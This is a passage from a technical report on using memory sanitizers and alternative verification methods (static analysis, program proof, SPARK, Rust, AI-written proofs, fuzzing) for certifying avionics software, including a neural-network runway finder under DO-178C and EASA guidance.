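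Tests of partition isolation have to run without ASan, so that a bad access reaches the processor's memory protection. If the runway finder tries to write into another partition's memory with ASan enabled, ASan should stop the program before the write takes place. The test then shows that the application contains an error, but not that the operating system would have blocked the write.

Cheptsov and Khoroshilov also say sanitizers guarantee that certain classes of error are absent on the path a test follows. This claim is too strong, because the same path can be safe for one array index and unsafe for another.

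The paper's conclusion goes further, calling clean runs with high coverage "solid proof that all the other measures taken function correctly". Clean runs are encouraging, but they could result from weak tests as well as from good reviews. These are all developers' claims about a prototype, and the paper does not report that any authority had accepted them.

### Certification of JetOS since the port

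JetOS has since moved much closer to certification. Solodelov's *ОСРВ JetOS*, an undated abstract probably from a 2026 conference, reports that GosNIIAS is developing JetOS to Level A for the cockpit displays of two Russian airliners, the MC-21-310 and the SJ-100. The project follows KT-178C, which Frontier India's *Russia Builds Its Own Aircraft Operating System for the MC-21 and SJ-100* describes as Russia's adaptation of DO-178C.

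The certifying authority normally audits such a project in four stages. JetOS had passed the audits of planning, development and verification, and the team was preparing for the final one. Solodelov says engineers were still verifying the system and correcting problems, and that ground and flight tests of the displays would follow.

Lenta.ru's *Радиоэлектронное оборудование для SJ-100 сертифицировали* (4 December 2026) reported that the Russian authority had issued all 33 certificates needed for the SJ-100's avionics. Certification of the whole aircraft is due in 2027. The article does not mention JetOS, so it is not evidence that the operating system has passed its final audit.

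Nothing in these announcements suggests that sanitizer results earned certification credit. In their slides *Развитие программных продуктов ГосНИИАС*, Solodelov and Kan (2023) list sanitizers among the development and debugging tools for JetOS. They mention a qualification package under the Russian equivalent of DO-330 for COVERest, the institute's structural coverage tool, but none for the sanitizers. In another abstract, *Применение ОСРВ JetOS при создании бортовых программно-аппаратных решений*, they describe verifying JetOS with their own test system and COVERest.

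This is consistent with using sanitizers to find bugs without claiming certification credit, although slides and abstracts may leave out details in the certification plan. JetOS may soon show that a team can use sanitizers on a Level A project, but that would not mean the authority had counted their results as evidence.

### Sanitizer reports and health monitoring

ARINC 653 systems respond to faults through health monitoring. An application can report an error by calling a service, or the operating system or hardware can detect a fault, according to a Tech Briefs note on NASA software. The system then takes an action that engineers configured in advance.

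PTC's *Partition HM table (ARINC for VxWorks code)* describes a configuration table that lists the states a partition can be in, the errors that can occur in each state, and the action for each error. Some systems handle faults at three levels, which the patent *Optimal multi-core health monitor architecture* identifies as the process, the partition and the module (the whole computer).

The JetOS developers connected their sanitizers to debugger scripts and do not describe a link to health monitoring. The runway team could create one by changing ASan's reporting function. When a check fails, the function would save the address and size of the access and its location in the code, then call the application error service.

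The team would also have to change the configured response to an error. Restarting the partition may make sense in flight, so that the pilots get the function back quickly, but in a sanitizer test it could erase the saved report. The runway finder might then process the next image correctly, and a test that checked only the final output would pass. It would be safer to stop the partition, preserve the report and fail the test automatically.

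Logs can also lose reports. The patent describes circular logs in memory, which overwrite their oldest entries when full. If the runway finder kept restarting and hitting the same error, the repeated reports could overwrite an earlier report of a different error. The test equipment should therefore copy each report out of the computer as soon as it appears.

Health monitoring may also react to the sanitizer's slowdown. In the timing example, the heavily checked path overruns its window by 1 ms, which the system could treat as a missed deadline. If it responds by restarting the partition, the test may never reach the code that contains a memory error. The team needs to record missed deadlines separately from sanitizer reports and repeat any test that a missed deadline interrupted.

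Some memory errors will reach health monitoring without an ASan report. Suppose a corrupted pointer contains an address far outside the partition. Before the access, ASan tries to read the shadow byte for that address. If the team reserved shadow memory only for the partition's own addresses, that byte does not exist, and the processor raises a fault during the check. The health monitor then records the shadow byte's address instead of the pointer's. An engineer can work backwards to the original address, but the team could save time by making ASan check first that the address is in range.

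Partition isolation lets the team instrument the runway finder without changing the applications in other partitions. If those applications' data and timing stay the same, a difference in the results is easier to trace to the runway finder. The slower clock complicates this because longer windows for one partition delay the others on the same processor.

Isolation also limits what a sanitizer can detect in messages. If another partition sends the runway finder a partly uninitialised message, MemorySanitizer in the receiving partition has no record of which bytes the sender wrote. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov suggest checking the data in the sending partition before sending it. The runway team could do this only if the other application's supplier agreed to build an instrumented version.

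### Sanitizers on other embedded systems

Developers outside aviation have also adapted sanitizers to small systems with no conventional operating system. Google's *address sanitizer for bare metal* (2024) describes testing firmware, the low-level software built into a device, with KASan, the version of ASan for operating system kernels. The engineers found and fixed more than 40 memory-safety bugs, some of them critical, and released a demonstration that runs in QEMU, which emulates a computer.

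This is better evidence than the JetOS paper provides that sanitizers find serious errors in embedded code. It does not show how many errors sanitizers would find in avionics, where requirements-based testing is more thorough. Google recommends KASan for ordinary tests and for fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

The open-source firmware project coreboot also has an ASan option. coreboot's *Address Sanitizer* recommends it to developers making large changes and lists out-of-bounds accesses and uses of out-of-scope variables among the errors ASan finds. Firmware starts before any operating system is available, so this is further evidence that ASan does not need one.

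Some embedded developers leave sanitizer checks in the released product. Google (2023) recommended two sanitizers for cellular baseband firmware, which handles a phone's radio connection and processes data from untrusted sources. The sanitizers are meant to stop attackers from exploiting unknown bugs.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the overhead. *LiteRSan* (2025) proposes a sanitizer for Rust that analyses the program and then adds checks selectively. Fewer checks would make it easier to keep a real-time schedule, but the runway finder is written in C, so the team could not simply switch to a tool that depends on Rust's rules.

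The closest alternative to the JetOS approach is *TestOS*, from the same institute, ISP RAS, which runs unit tests on the target hardware. It supports ASan, MemorySanitizer and UBSan, and measures coverage with COVERest. It runs on ARM, PowerPC, MIPS and x86 processors with as little as 2 MB of memory, although a program with a sanitizer may need more. ISP RAS has developed TestOS since 2019 and reports that the aerospace industry uses it, but does not name any projects or describe the errors found.

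Unit tests would let the runway team run the sanitizer on the real processor without fitting the whole application into its partition and schedule. Because these tests would miss errors in how components interact, the team could then run the complete program under the ARINC 653 system with a slower clock. Starting with unit tests would leave fewer errors to investigate by the time the team had to deal with missed deadlines.

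## Other ways to show that memory errors are absent

Unlike a sanitizer run, some methods can cover every possible input or examine the flight build directly. The runway team should compare these methods before qualifying ASan, because one of them may provide the same evidence with less work.

### Sound static analysis

A static analyser is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. If a sound analyser raises no alarms, no input can cause such an error, provided that its assumptions about the program hold. Many popular analysers are not sound, because their developers accept some missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms.

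Sound analysers for C usually rely on abstract interpretation, which replaces a variable's exact value with an approximation that includes every value it could have. The simplest approximation is a range. Suppose the runway finder rejects images wider than 640 pixels, then copies each row into a 640-pixel buffer. The analyser would reason as follows:

1. The width arrives from the camera as a 16-bit number, so it could be anything from 0 to 65,535.
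2. After the check, the width is at most 640.
3. The loop's index runs from 0 to one less than the width, so it is at most 639.
4. The buffer has elements 0 to 639, so every write is inside it.

If the programmer had forgotten the check, the index could reach 65,534 and the analyser would raise an alarm, even if no test used a wide image.

Approximation also causes false alarms. Suppose the code aligns narrow images with the right-hand end of the buffer:

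```c
row[640 - width + i] = pixel;
```

The index never exceeds 639, because `i` is always less than `width`. But an analyser that tracks only separate ranges would compute a maximum of 639 for both `640 - width` and `i`, add them, and report that the index could reach 1,278. An analyser that also tracks the relation between `i` and `width` avoids this false alarm but needs more time and memory.

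This makes a sound analyser the reverse of ASan. An alarm may mean nothing, but the absence of alarms is strong evidence.

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes Airbus's use of Astrée, a sound analyser that looks for run-time errors in C programs. Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms, but only after it was specialised for control software that Airbus generates from graphical models. The runway finder's image code is a different kind of program, so the team should expect more alarms, and an engineer would have to resolve each one.

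Certification credit is fairly straightforward when an analyser replaces a manual review. Souyris and colleagues treat the analyser as another way to meet the same objective, as long as the applicant qualifies the tool. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, now sets the conditions for this credit, and the FAA recognises it in AC 20-115D.

Airbus's published record is less clear about memory errors. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) reports that Airbus earns credit on many products with analysers that calculate maximum stack use or worst-case execution time, or check data flow. It describes Astrée separately, as used "prior to certification", which suggests that Airbus had not yet claimed credit for it. The stack analyser is still a helpful precedent, because a stack overflow is a memory error and the tool examines the binary program, so its result applies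 directly to the flight build.

### Program proof under DO-333

Astrée looks for a fixed list of errors. Program proof can also show that a function meets its requirements, but engineers first have to write those requirements as a formal contract. The contract has a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy. For the copying function, the precondition could be that the width is at most 640, and the postcondition could be that the buffer contains the whole row.

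The proof tool works backwards through the code from the postcondition and calculates what must be true beforehand. Each array write adds a condition, such as the index being between 0 and 639. A theorem prover then tries to derive all the conditions from the precondition. For a loop, an engineer usually has to supply an invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass.

Since 2002, Airbus has used a proof tool called Caveat in place of unit tests on some of its software, with certification credit. This raises a problem with structural coverage, because a proof does not execute any code. DO-333 replaces coverage measurement with four activities, according to AdaCore:

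- checking every assumption that the proof relies on
- showing that the requirements define an output for every input condition, and the reverse
- looking for outputs that depend on inputs they should not depend on
- looking for extraneous code, which no requirement explains

These activities apply to a function that the team has proved completely. In *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof*, Le, Correnson and colleagues describe a function with 12 formal specifications, one of which an automatic prover could not prove because it involved floating-point arithmetic. The engineer then had to finish the proof by hand or abandon it and test the whole function, which would take at least 10 test cases. They propose a coverage measure that would let engineers keep the proofs and add a few tests, but it is not part of DO-333. The runway finder calculates positions in floating point, so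 the team could easily have the same problem.

Airbus avoids it by choosing one method for each function. In a small example based on real avionics software, Brahmi and colleagues could verify about 90% of the implementation by proof. About 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants.

Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but Brahmi and colleagues reported that it had not reached this target. They expected a productivity gain of 50% on two medium-sized projects, although they had no firm measurements.

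A proof about source code also does not cover errors that the compiler introduces. Airbus addresses this with CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that its output behaves like the source code. Brahmi and colleagues were moving it into operational projects. AdaCore calls the problem an "open topic" and suggests another method for SPARK, its language for program proof, which is to run the higher-level tests once with the contracts switched on as run-time checks. If no check fails, the compiler has probably translated the code correctly. But this tests an instrumented build, so the team would again have to explain how that build differs from the flight build.

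A team that cares mainly about the accuracy of the reported position still has to deal with memory errors. Souyris and colleagues warn that undefined behaviour, such as an out-of-bounds write, can invalidate a proof of any other requirement. Airbus therefore uses Astrée to check assumptions that the proof tool makes about pointers and arithmetic.

### Ada, SPARK and Rust

Some programming languages prevent or detect memory errors themselves. Ada compilers check each array index against the bounds of that array. An Ada version of the runway finder would therefore detect the write from `pixels` into `runway_found` that ASan misses, without redzones.

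If the team leaves these checks in the flight build, the requirements must state what happens when one fails. AdaCore describes a "last chance handler" that records the error and shuts down the application, which may then restart. It also describes a stricter setting, in which the subprogram that detects an error must also handle it. At Level A, the checks may need the same extra verification as UBSan's checks.

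Ada does not rule out every memory error. Programmers can still free memory while other pointers to it exist, although they have to use the procedure `Unchecked_Deallocation`, which is easy to find in a review.

SPARK is a subset of Ada that leaves out features that make proof difficult. Its proof tool can show that no run-time check will ever fail. AdaCore gives this line as an example:

```ada
Arr (Index) := (X * Y) / Z;
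```

A reviewer would have to establish that all four variables have values, that the index is in range, that the multiplication cannot overflow, that `Z` is not zero and that the result fits in the array. The SPARK tool checks all of this automatically and reports anything it cannot prove. AdaCore, the tool's vendor, says this almost entirely replaces manual reviews. AdaCore also links the results to several DO-333 objectives, including the accuracy and consistency of source code.

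The runway finder is a C program, so the team would have to rewrite some of it to use SPARK. The team could rewrite only the image-handling functions, since SPARK code can work with code in other languages. The proof would then depend on the C code passing valid data, so the team should keep run-time checks where the two languages meet.

In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects programs that could use freed memory or contain data races, and the program checks array indexes as it runs. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, which the team would have to verify in other ways.

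DO-178C does not approve or prohibit programming languages, so an applicant can propose Rust but gets no credit just for choosing it. If a team relied on the compiler's rules to skip part of a review, the compiler would need to be qualified as a verification tool for that use. Ferrous Systems obtained qualification for its Rust compiler, Ferrocene, under automotive and industrial safety standards in 2023, but that qualification does not carry over to DO-178C. AdaCore also supports Rust, but its DO-178C guide covers the objectives only for Ada and SPARK. A team that chose Rust would have to write more of the certification argument itself.

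### Proofs written by AI

Proof has traditionally taken too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude, the company's AI model, wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem, and the project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

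The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to a library. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system, checked each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

The proofs concern compiled RISC-V code, so they also cover errors that the compiler introduced. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, and roughly 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the proofs apply to corrected versions of the libraries.

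The results do not show that the libraries produce the right outputs or that other ways of calling them are safe. They also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves.

A similar proof for the runway finder could cover every image up to a chosen size, which would be much stronger than a clean ASan run. To earn avionics credit, the team would still need to do the following:

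- **Define the property.** Compiled code does not keep C's boundaries between fields, so the team must state whether a write from `pixels` into `runway_found` counts as an error. It must also trace the property to a requirement.
- **Prove it for the flight build.** The proof must cover the actual executable, on the aircraft's processor, with ARINC 653 services in place of Linux.
- **Justify the model.** DO-333 requires applicants to justify the formal method and its assumptions, which here include the models of the processor and operating system.
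- **Qualify the proof checker.** The AI would not need qualification if a qualified checker verified every proof.
- **Meet the remaining objectives.** The team would still have to test the software on the target hardware.

Another project shows that AI can already write proofs about unmodified production code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the Arm machine code for the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules.

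An error in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof meaningless, so people have to review them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs take less effort. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their point applies to certification, where reviewers would spend most of their time on the specification and the model. Memory safety should be easier to specify than most requirements, because the same definition can serve many programs.

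### Observing a program without adding code

The team could also leave the program unchanged and observe it from outside. In *Test Suite Coverage Measurement and Reporting for Testing an Operating System*, Felbinger, Sherrill and colleagues did this in 2015 with RTEMS, an open-source real-time operating system. They ran it in a modified QEMU emulator that recorded which instructions ran and which way each branch went. Another tool then matched the instruction addresses to lines of source code.

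They ran 421 tests on two emulated processors, with a limit of three minutes per test:

| Emulated processor | Passed | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 386 | 399 | 1 | 21 |
| LEON2 | 409 | 10 | 2 |

The results showed that some code was only partly tested, though the developers had believed it was tested. The tools measured instruction and branch coverage but not MC/DC, so they would not have been enough for Level A.

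The main advantage is that when developers repeat the tests on the target hardware, as they still must, they can run the same executable and compare the results. The runway team would have to explain differences between the emulator and the real computer, especially in timing, but not between an instrumented build and the flight build.

Coverage records do not reveal memory errors, but an emulator could also record every memory access and report reads of memory that the program had never written, or writes to memory that nothing uses. Without redzones, though, a write just past the end of one array often lands in the next variable, and the emulator would treat the address as valid. This method would probably miss more buffer overflows than ASan.

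Many processors can also record the branches they take and send this record out through a debug port while the software runs on the real hardware. The record is useful for measuring coverage and timing, but it often leaves out the addresses of data accesses. Without those addresses, it cannot show that a write landed outside its buffer.

### Credit for security testing

Sanitizers may be easier to justify as part of security testing. DO-326A describes the security process for aircraft certification, and DO-356A describes methods for carrying it out. Their European equivalents are ED-202A and ED-203A.

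In 2020, EASA added CS 25.1319, a security requirement for large aeroplanes. Its AMC 20-42 refers applicants to the European documents. In August 2024, the FAA proposed a similar rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Before that, it had set security requirements through special conditions for individual designs. The team should agree with the authority on which rule and which revision of each document apply to its project.

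DO-356A includes attack-based testing, called "refutation", in which testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure. Methods can include fuzzing and penetration testing. The amount of testing depends on the security risk, so DO-356A does not require fuzzing every program on the aircraft.

A sanitizer would make fuzzing more effective, because a fuzzer alone mostly detects crashes and hangs. The generated inputs do not have to come from software requirements, which removes one of the obstacles to using random tests under DO-178C.

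The team could therefore propose fuzzing with ASan in its Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, the security counterpart of its software plan. If an input causes an ASan report, the team should also run it on the flight build to find out what an attacker could achieve there. Running a million images without an ASan report would be evidence of a serious attempt to find errors, but the security credit would not satisfy a DO-178C objective by itself.

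The value of this work also depends on what an attacker can reach. If the camera has its own cable to the computer, an attacker may find it easier to tamper with a runway database that airline staff update regularly, so the team would do better to fuzz the code that reads the database.

### Choosing between the methods

For existing C code, it makes sense to start with a sound static analyser, then use ASan to investigate accesses that the analyser cannot decide. A team starting a new program could choose SPARK for the code that handles outside data and avoid much of this work. The table compares the methods.

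| Method | Guarantee | Artefact examined | Disturbance | Route to credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer tests | No detected errors for the tested inputs | Instrumented build | Large changes to timing and memory | Supporting evidence, if the authority agrees |
| Sound static analysis | No errors of the listed kinds for any input | Usually source code | None | DO-333 with a qualified tool |
| Program proof, including SPARK | The code meets its contract for any valid input | Source code | None | DO-333, with evidence about the compiled code |
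| Ada run-time checks | The program detects an invalid index when it occurs | Flight build, if the checks stay | None, if the checks stay | Ordinary DO-178C verification |
| Rust without `unsafe` code | No use of freed memory or data races | Source code | None | Ordinary DO-178C verification |
| AI-written proof of compiled code | No crash or memory error within the model and input limit | Compiled test program | None | DO-333 in principle |
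| Emulator or hardware trace | A record of what ran, not proof of memory safety | Flight build | An emulator changes the timing | Structural coverage |
| Fuzzing with a sanitizer | No detected errors for the generated inputs | Instrumented build | Large changes to timing and memory | Refutation under DO-356A, if the authority agrees |

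## Checking the code that runs a neural network

The runway finder has three parts that can fail in different ways. The trained model consists of the network's layers and its weights, the numbers set by training. The inference code is conventional software that loads the model and computes the network's outputs. The surrounding application fetches the camera images, passes them to the inference code and turns the outputs into a position. A sanitizer can check the inference code and the application because both are programs, but it can't check the model, which is data.

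Suppose the camera supplies 640 × 480 greyscale images with one byte per pixel, or 307,200 bytes each. A programmer wrote the inference code for colour images, which have three bytes per pixel, so it tries to read 921,600 bytes. It reaches the end of the buffer a third of the way down the image, and ASan stops the program at the next byte. The flight build would probably keep reading past the buffer and compute a position from whatever data it found there.

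Now suppose the image format is correct, but the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway. The inference code still multiplies the right pixels by the right weights, and every access stays inside its array. The resulting position is wrong, but ASan reports nothing because the program has no memory error.

### Why one image can cover all the code

Most of a network's work happens in a few short loops. This one computes a layer with 512 inputs and 32 outputs:

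```c
for (o = 0; o < 32; o++) {
    sum = bias[o];
    for (i = 0; i < 512; i++)
        sum += weight[o][i] * in[i];
    out[o] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

Any image executes every statement. Apart from the loop conditions, the only decision is whether `sum` is positive, and one image will usually produce both results among the 32 outputs. Because that decision has a single condition, the same image also achieves MC/DC. If the team replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network could no longer detect runways, but coverage would probably still be complete and ASan would still report no errors.

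A single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Collins Aerospace (2023) adds in a slide presentation that coverage of a network cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient training data.

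A clean sanitizer run with full coverage samples very little of the model's behaviour. If an image has 307,200 pixels and each pixel can take 256 values, there are 256^307,200 possible images, and the team might test 10,000 of them. Only a tiny fraction of the possible images matter, but that is still far too many to test one by one.

However, the simplicity of these loops makes their memory safety easier to check. The addresses that the loop above reads and writes depend only on the layer's dimensions, not on the pixels or weights. If the dimensions never change, a run on one image checks the same accesses as a run on any other, so a clean run is much stronger evidence than it usually is for conventional code.

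This reasoning fails wherever a value computed from the image becomes an index or a size, which often happens just after the network has finished. Suppose the network proposes possible runway positions, and the application copies those with a score above 0.5 into an array of 20. An image that produces 21 such positions overflows the array, and the 10,000 test images may not include one. The team can test this case without finding such an image by passing invented network outputs, including a set with 21 high scores, directly to this part of the application. It should concentrate its robustness tests there.

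### Memory errors in inference libraries

Inference libraries have had memory errors. In September 2020, TensorFlow's developers published several security advisories about TensorFlow Lite, the version of Google's machine-learning framework for phones and embedded devices. The table describes four of the errors, with their numbers in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities. A tensor is an array that holds a network's data, and an operator is one step of the computation, such as a convolution.

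| Error | Cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-15208 | A check that two tensors had the same size ran only in debug builds | Reads or writes past the end of the smaller tensor |
| CVE-2020-15210 | The library let a model use the same tensor as an operator's input and output | A crash or corrupted memory, depending on the operator |
| CVE-2020-15211 | The library accepted −1, its marker for an absent optional tensor, where a tensor was required | Accesses outside an array |
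| CVE-2020-15214 | An operator worked out the size of its output from the last number in a list, which it assumed was sorted | Writes past the end of an output that was too small |

The advisories mainly concerned attackers who supply a malicious model. The runway team controls its own model, so that danger is smaller, but a faulty conversion tool could still produce a malformed one. The last error can also depend on the values in a tensor, so a model that works with one image might fail with another.

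CVE-2020-15208 is a good reason to compile the instrumented and flight builds with the same debug settings. If only the instrumented build includes debug checks, the team is testing different code from what will fly.

**Reused buffers** are harder for ASan to check. Embedded inference libraries often keep all their tensors in one large block, called an arena, and reuse the space when a tensor is no longer needed. ASan treats the arena as a single object, with no redzones between the tensors. If the greyscale image from the first example were in an arena, the code could read past it into another tensor without ASan reporting an error.

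The plan for reusing the space can also be wrong. Suppose a network uses the output of layer 1 again in layer 5, but the library has already overwritten it with the output of layer 3. Layer 5 then reads the wrong data, but neither ASan nor MemorySanitizer would report this because the memory is valid and initialised.

The team could deal with both problems by making another test build that gives every tensor its own buffer, so that ASan can put redzones around each one. Comparing this build's outputs with those of the arena version may also reveal a tensor that the library overwrote too early. If there is too little memory for separate buffers, the team can keep the arena, leave gaps between tensors, and call ASan's functions to mark the gaps as off limits, along with each tensor once it is no longer needed.

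A chip supplier may provide a custom operator, such as a faster convolution, as a precompiled library or in assembly code, so ASan could leave the most heavily used part of the network unchecked. The team could run the same tests with a plain C version of the operator, but a clean result would apply only to that version.

### Tools for accelerators

ASan on the main processor does not check code that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator. Developers call the functions that run there kernels, although they have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system. Several tools can check them:

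- **Compute Sanitizer**, from Nvidia, contains four tools for programs written in CUDA, the company's GPU programming system. They detect invalid memory accesses, uninitialised memory, data races in the memory that threads share, and incorrect synchronisation. It adds its checks while the program runs, so the team does not need to recompile the program.
- **AMD's version of ASan** adds compiler checks to GPU kernels as well as to the code on the main processor. It works only on some AMD GPUs.
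- **Oclgrind** simulates a device for OpenCL, a programming standard that many manufacturers support. It can find invalid accesses and data races without the real accelerator, but tells the team little about timing.

These tools also have trouble with memory that a library divides up itself. PyTorch, another machine-learning framework, normally keeps blocks of GPU memory for reuse. Its documentation tells developers to switch this off when they look for memory errors with Nvidia's older checking tool.

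An accelerator in an avionics computer may have no sanitizer. If the network runs on a programmable logic chip instead of as software, the team has to use hardware verification to find errors inside the network. A sanitizer can still check the software that prepares the chip's inputs and reads its outputs.

### Code generators for certification

TensorFlow Lite is an interpreter. It reads the model from a file at run time and calls a general-purpose function for each operator. This is convenient for phone apps, which may need to replace their models. For certification, it means that tensor sizes are variables and that the library may contain operators the runway finder never uses.

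A static code generator avoids this by turning one trained model into a C program with fixed dimensions. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that does this for safety-critical systems. It generates C code from a trained feed-forward network, in which data passes through the layers without looping back. The code is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, to be traceable, and to allow a separate tool to calculate its worst-case execution time.

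Code like this is also easier to check for memory errors. In the loop above, every index has a fixed limit, so a sound static analyser should be able to prove every access safe. ASan would then add little for these loops, though the team might still use it on the application code around them.

Neither the analyser nor ASan would detect weights that the generator wrote in the wrong order. The team would therefore have to qualify the generator under Criterion 1 or verify the generated code. Verifying the code is probably cheaper for one small network. The team would review and test the generated loops like any other C code, then compare the program's outputs with the trained model's.

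### EASA's objectives for the implemented model

Before a trained model flies, engineers remove the parts used only for training, convert the model to another format, optimise it for the target computer and build it into software. EASA addresses these changes in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024.

EASA can refer to the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency will handle a particular question in one project. The paper is not a regulation, though, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. One of the paper's examples is a visual landing guidance system developed with the Swiss company Daedalean, so the runway team can compare its plans with a similar application.

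Twelve objectives cover implementation of the model, which EASA calls the inference model once it is ready to run on the target. These are the most relevant for the runway team:

- **IMP-01** asks for implementation requirements, including memory, worst-case execution time and the tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with the trained model's.
- **IMP-04** asks the applicant to identify every conversion and optimisation after training and check its effect on the model's behaviour and performance.
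- **IMP-05** asks for proper development of the software and hardware.
- **IMP-06** asks the applicant to verify that none of the changes has harmed the properties that the model should keep. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods.
- **IMP-07** asks for an analysis of the differences between the training computer and the one used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries.
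- **IMP-08** asks the applicant to measure the inference model's performance on the test data set and explain any change in the metrics.
- **IMP-11** asks for requirements-based tests, which should include tests on the target platform.

IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. The runway team could run the full set of test images on the flight build, and would then not have to argue that a workstation behaves the same way.

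None of the twelve objectives mentions sanitizers or instrumented builds. The closest statement is under IMP-05, where EASA expects AMC 20-115D to be sufficient for the software but says that it may need additions for issues such as memory management. The team could cite this to show that its concern about memory errors is reasonable, but not as acceptance of a sanitizer, because EASA does not say what the additions should contain.

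In the concept paper, EASA says that existing hardware guidance does not account for the complex interference mechanisms or unpredictable pipelining of GPUs, and that GPUs will need their own guidance. A clean run with Compute Sanitizer would not make up for the missing guidance.

If a team buys a ready-made model, EASA also asks it to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them.

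### Comparing floating-point results

The tolerances in IMP-01 are for comparing the inference model with the trained model, where optimisation may deliberately reduce the model's precision. The runway team also needs to compare the flight build with the instrumented build. It should use a separate, much stricter tolerance for this, because a sanitizer should not change the calculation.

Two builds of the same source code can produce slightly different floating-point results because computers round after most operations. In single precision, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 if the program does the subtraction first. If it adds 1 to −100,000,000 first, the result is 0, because single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart. Compilers generally keep the order in the source code, but options such as Clang's "fast math" allow them to change it.

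Many processors can also multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a and b are both 1 + 2⁻¹², and c is −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). Separate instructions give exactly 0 for a × b + c, while the combined instruction gives 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The compiler's settings determine which version the program uses, so an instrumented build with less optimisation may give different results even if the sanitizer's checks don't affect the arithmetic.

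ASan can also change the order of arithmetic operations indirectly. Some mathematical libraries choose this order based on where an array starts in memory, and ASan moves arrays. ASan also slows threads, so on a multicore computer they may finish in a different order and add their results in that order.

The team can separate these causes by making a control build, which uses the same compiler and options as the instrumented build but leaves the sanitizer out:

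1. Run the flight build twice on the same images. If the results differ, look for uninitialised data or a dependence on thread order before comparing it with anything else.
2. Compare the flight build with the control build. This shows the effect of the compiler and its options, and a small tolerance is reasonable here.
3. Compare the control build with the instrumented build. Aim for identical results, down to the last bit, and investigate any difference.

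If the flight build uses the same compiler and options as the instrumented build, it can serve as the control, and the team can skip step 2. Some projects will not get identical results in step 3 because of their math libraries. They would need a tolerance there too, and an explanation of why the library causes the difference.

The tolerance should come from the expected rounding error, not from the accuracy requirement. For a sum of n products, a standard bound on the difference between two single-precision results is approximately:

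difference ≤ 2 × n × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the products' absolute values)

The bound applies to additions in any order, as long as both builds start with the same inputs. Suppose a layer adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 50. The two results should differ by no more than 2 × 1,000 × 2⁻²⁴ × 50, or about 0.006. The actual difference will usually be much smaller, because many rounding errors cancel. A difference of 0.5 would be more than 80 times the limit, so the team should look for another cause, such as uninitialised memory.

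For a network with many layers, this calculation becomes too pessimistic to be useful, because each layer can amplify the errors from the one before. The team can instead test one layer at a time, giving both builds the same recorded inputs. It can then measure the differences at the final output on a set of development images and, before the formal tests, choose a fixed tolerance slightly above the largest difference. The layer tests help confirm that the measured differences were only rounding errors.

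A small numerical difference can still change a decision. Suppose the runway finder reports a runway when the score is above 0.5, and the tolerance for the score is 0.001. One image scores 0.5004 in the flight build and 0.4998 in the control build. The scores agree within the tolerance, but only the flight build reports a runway. The team should compare scores as well as decisions and list every image on which the decision changed. If only one or two images change and their scores are this close to 0.5, rounding is a good explanation, but it would not explain a change from 0.9 to 0.1.

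Outputs from different builds are easier to compare when the network uses only integers. Many embedded networks store weights and inputs as 8-bit integers and add their products in a 32-bit integer. Each product is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a sum of up to 131,071 products cannot overflow. Without overflow, integer addition gives the same result in any order, so the team can require identical outputs from all the builds. UBSan can check for signed overflow during the tests.

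The team should also compare the inference model with the trained model image by image. Suppose the average position error on the test set is 2 metres for the trained model and 2.1 metres for the inference model. The two models' positions could still be 30 metres apart on one image. IMP-08 concerns overall performance, so the team needs the image-by-image tolerance to find that case.

### EASA's proposed rules

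EASA has begun to turn its concept papers into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to an EASA conference paper (2026). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them.

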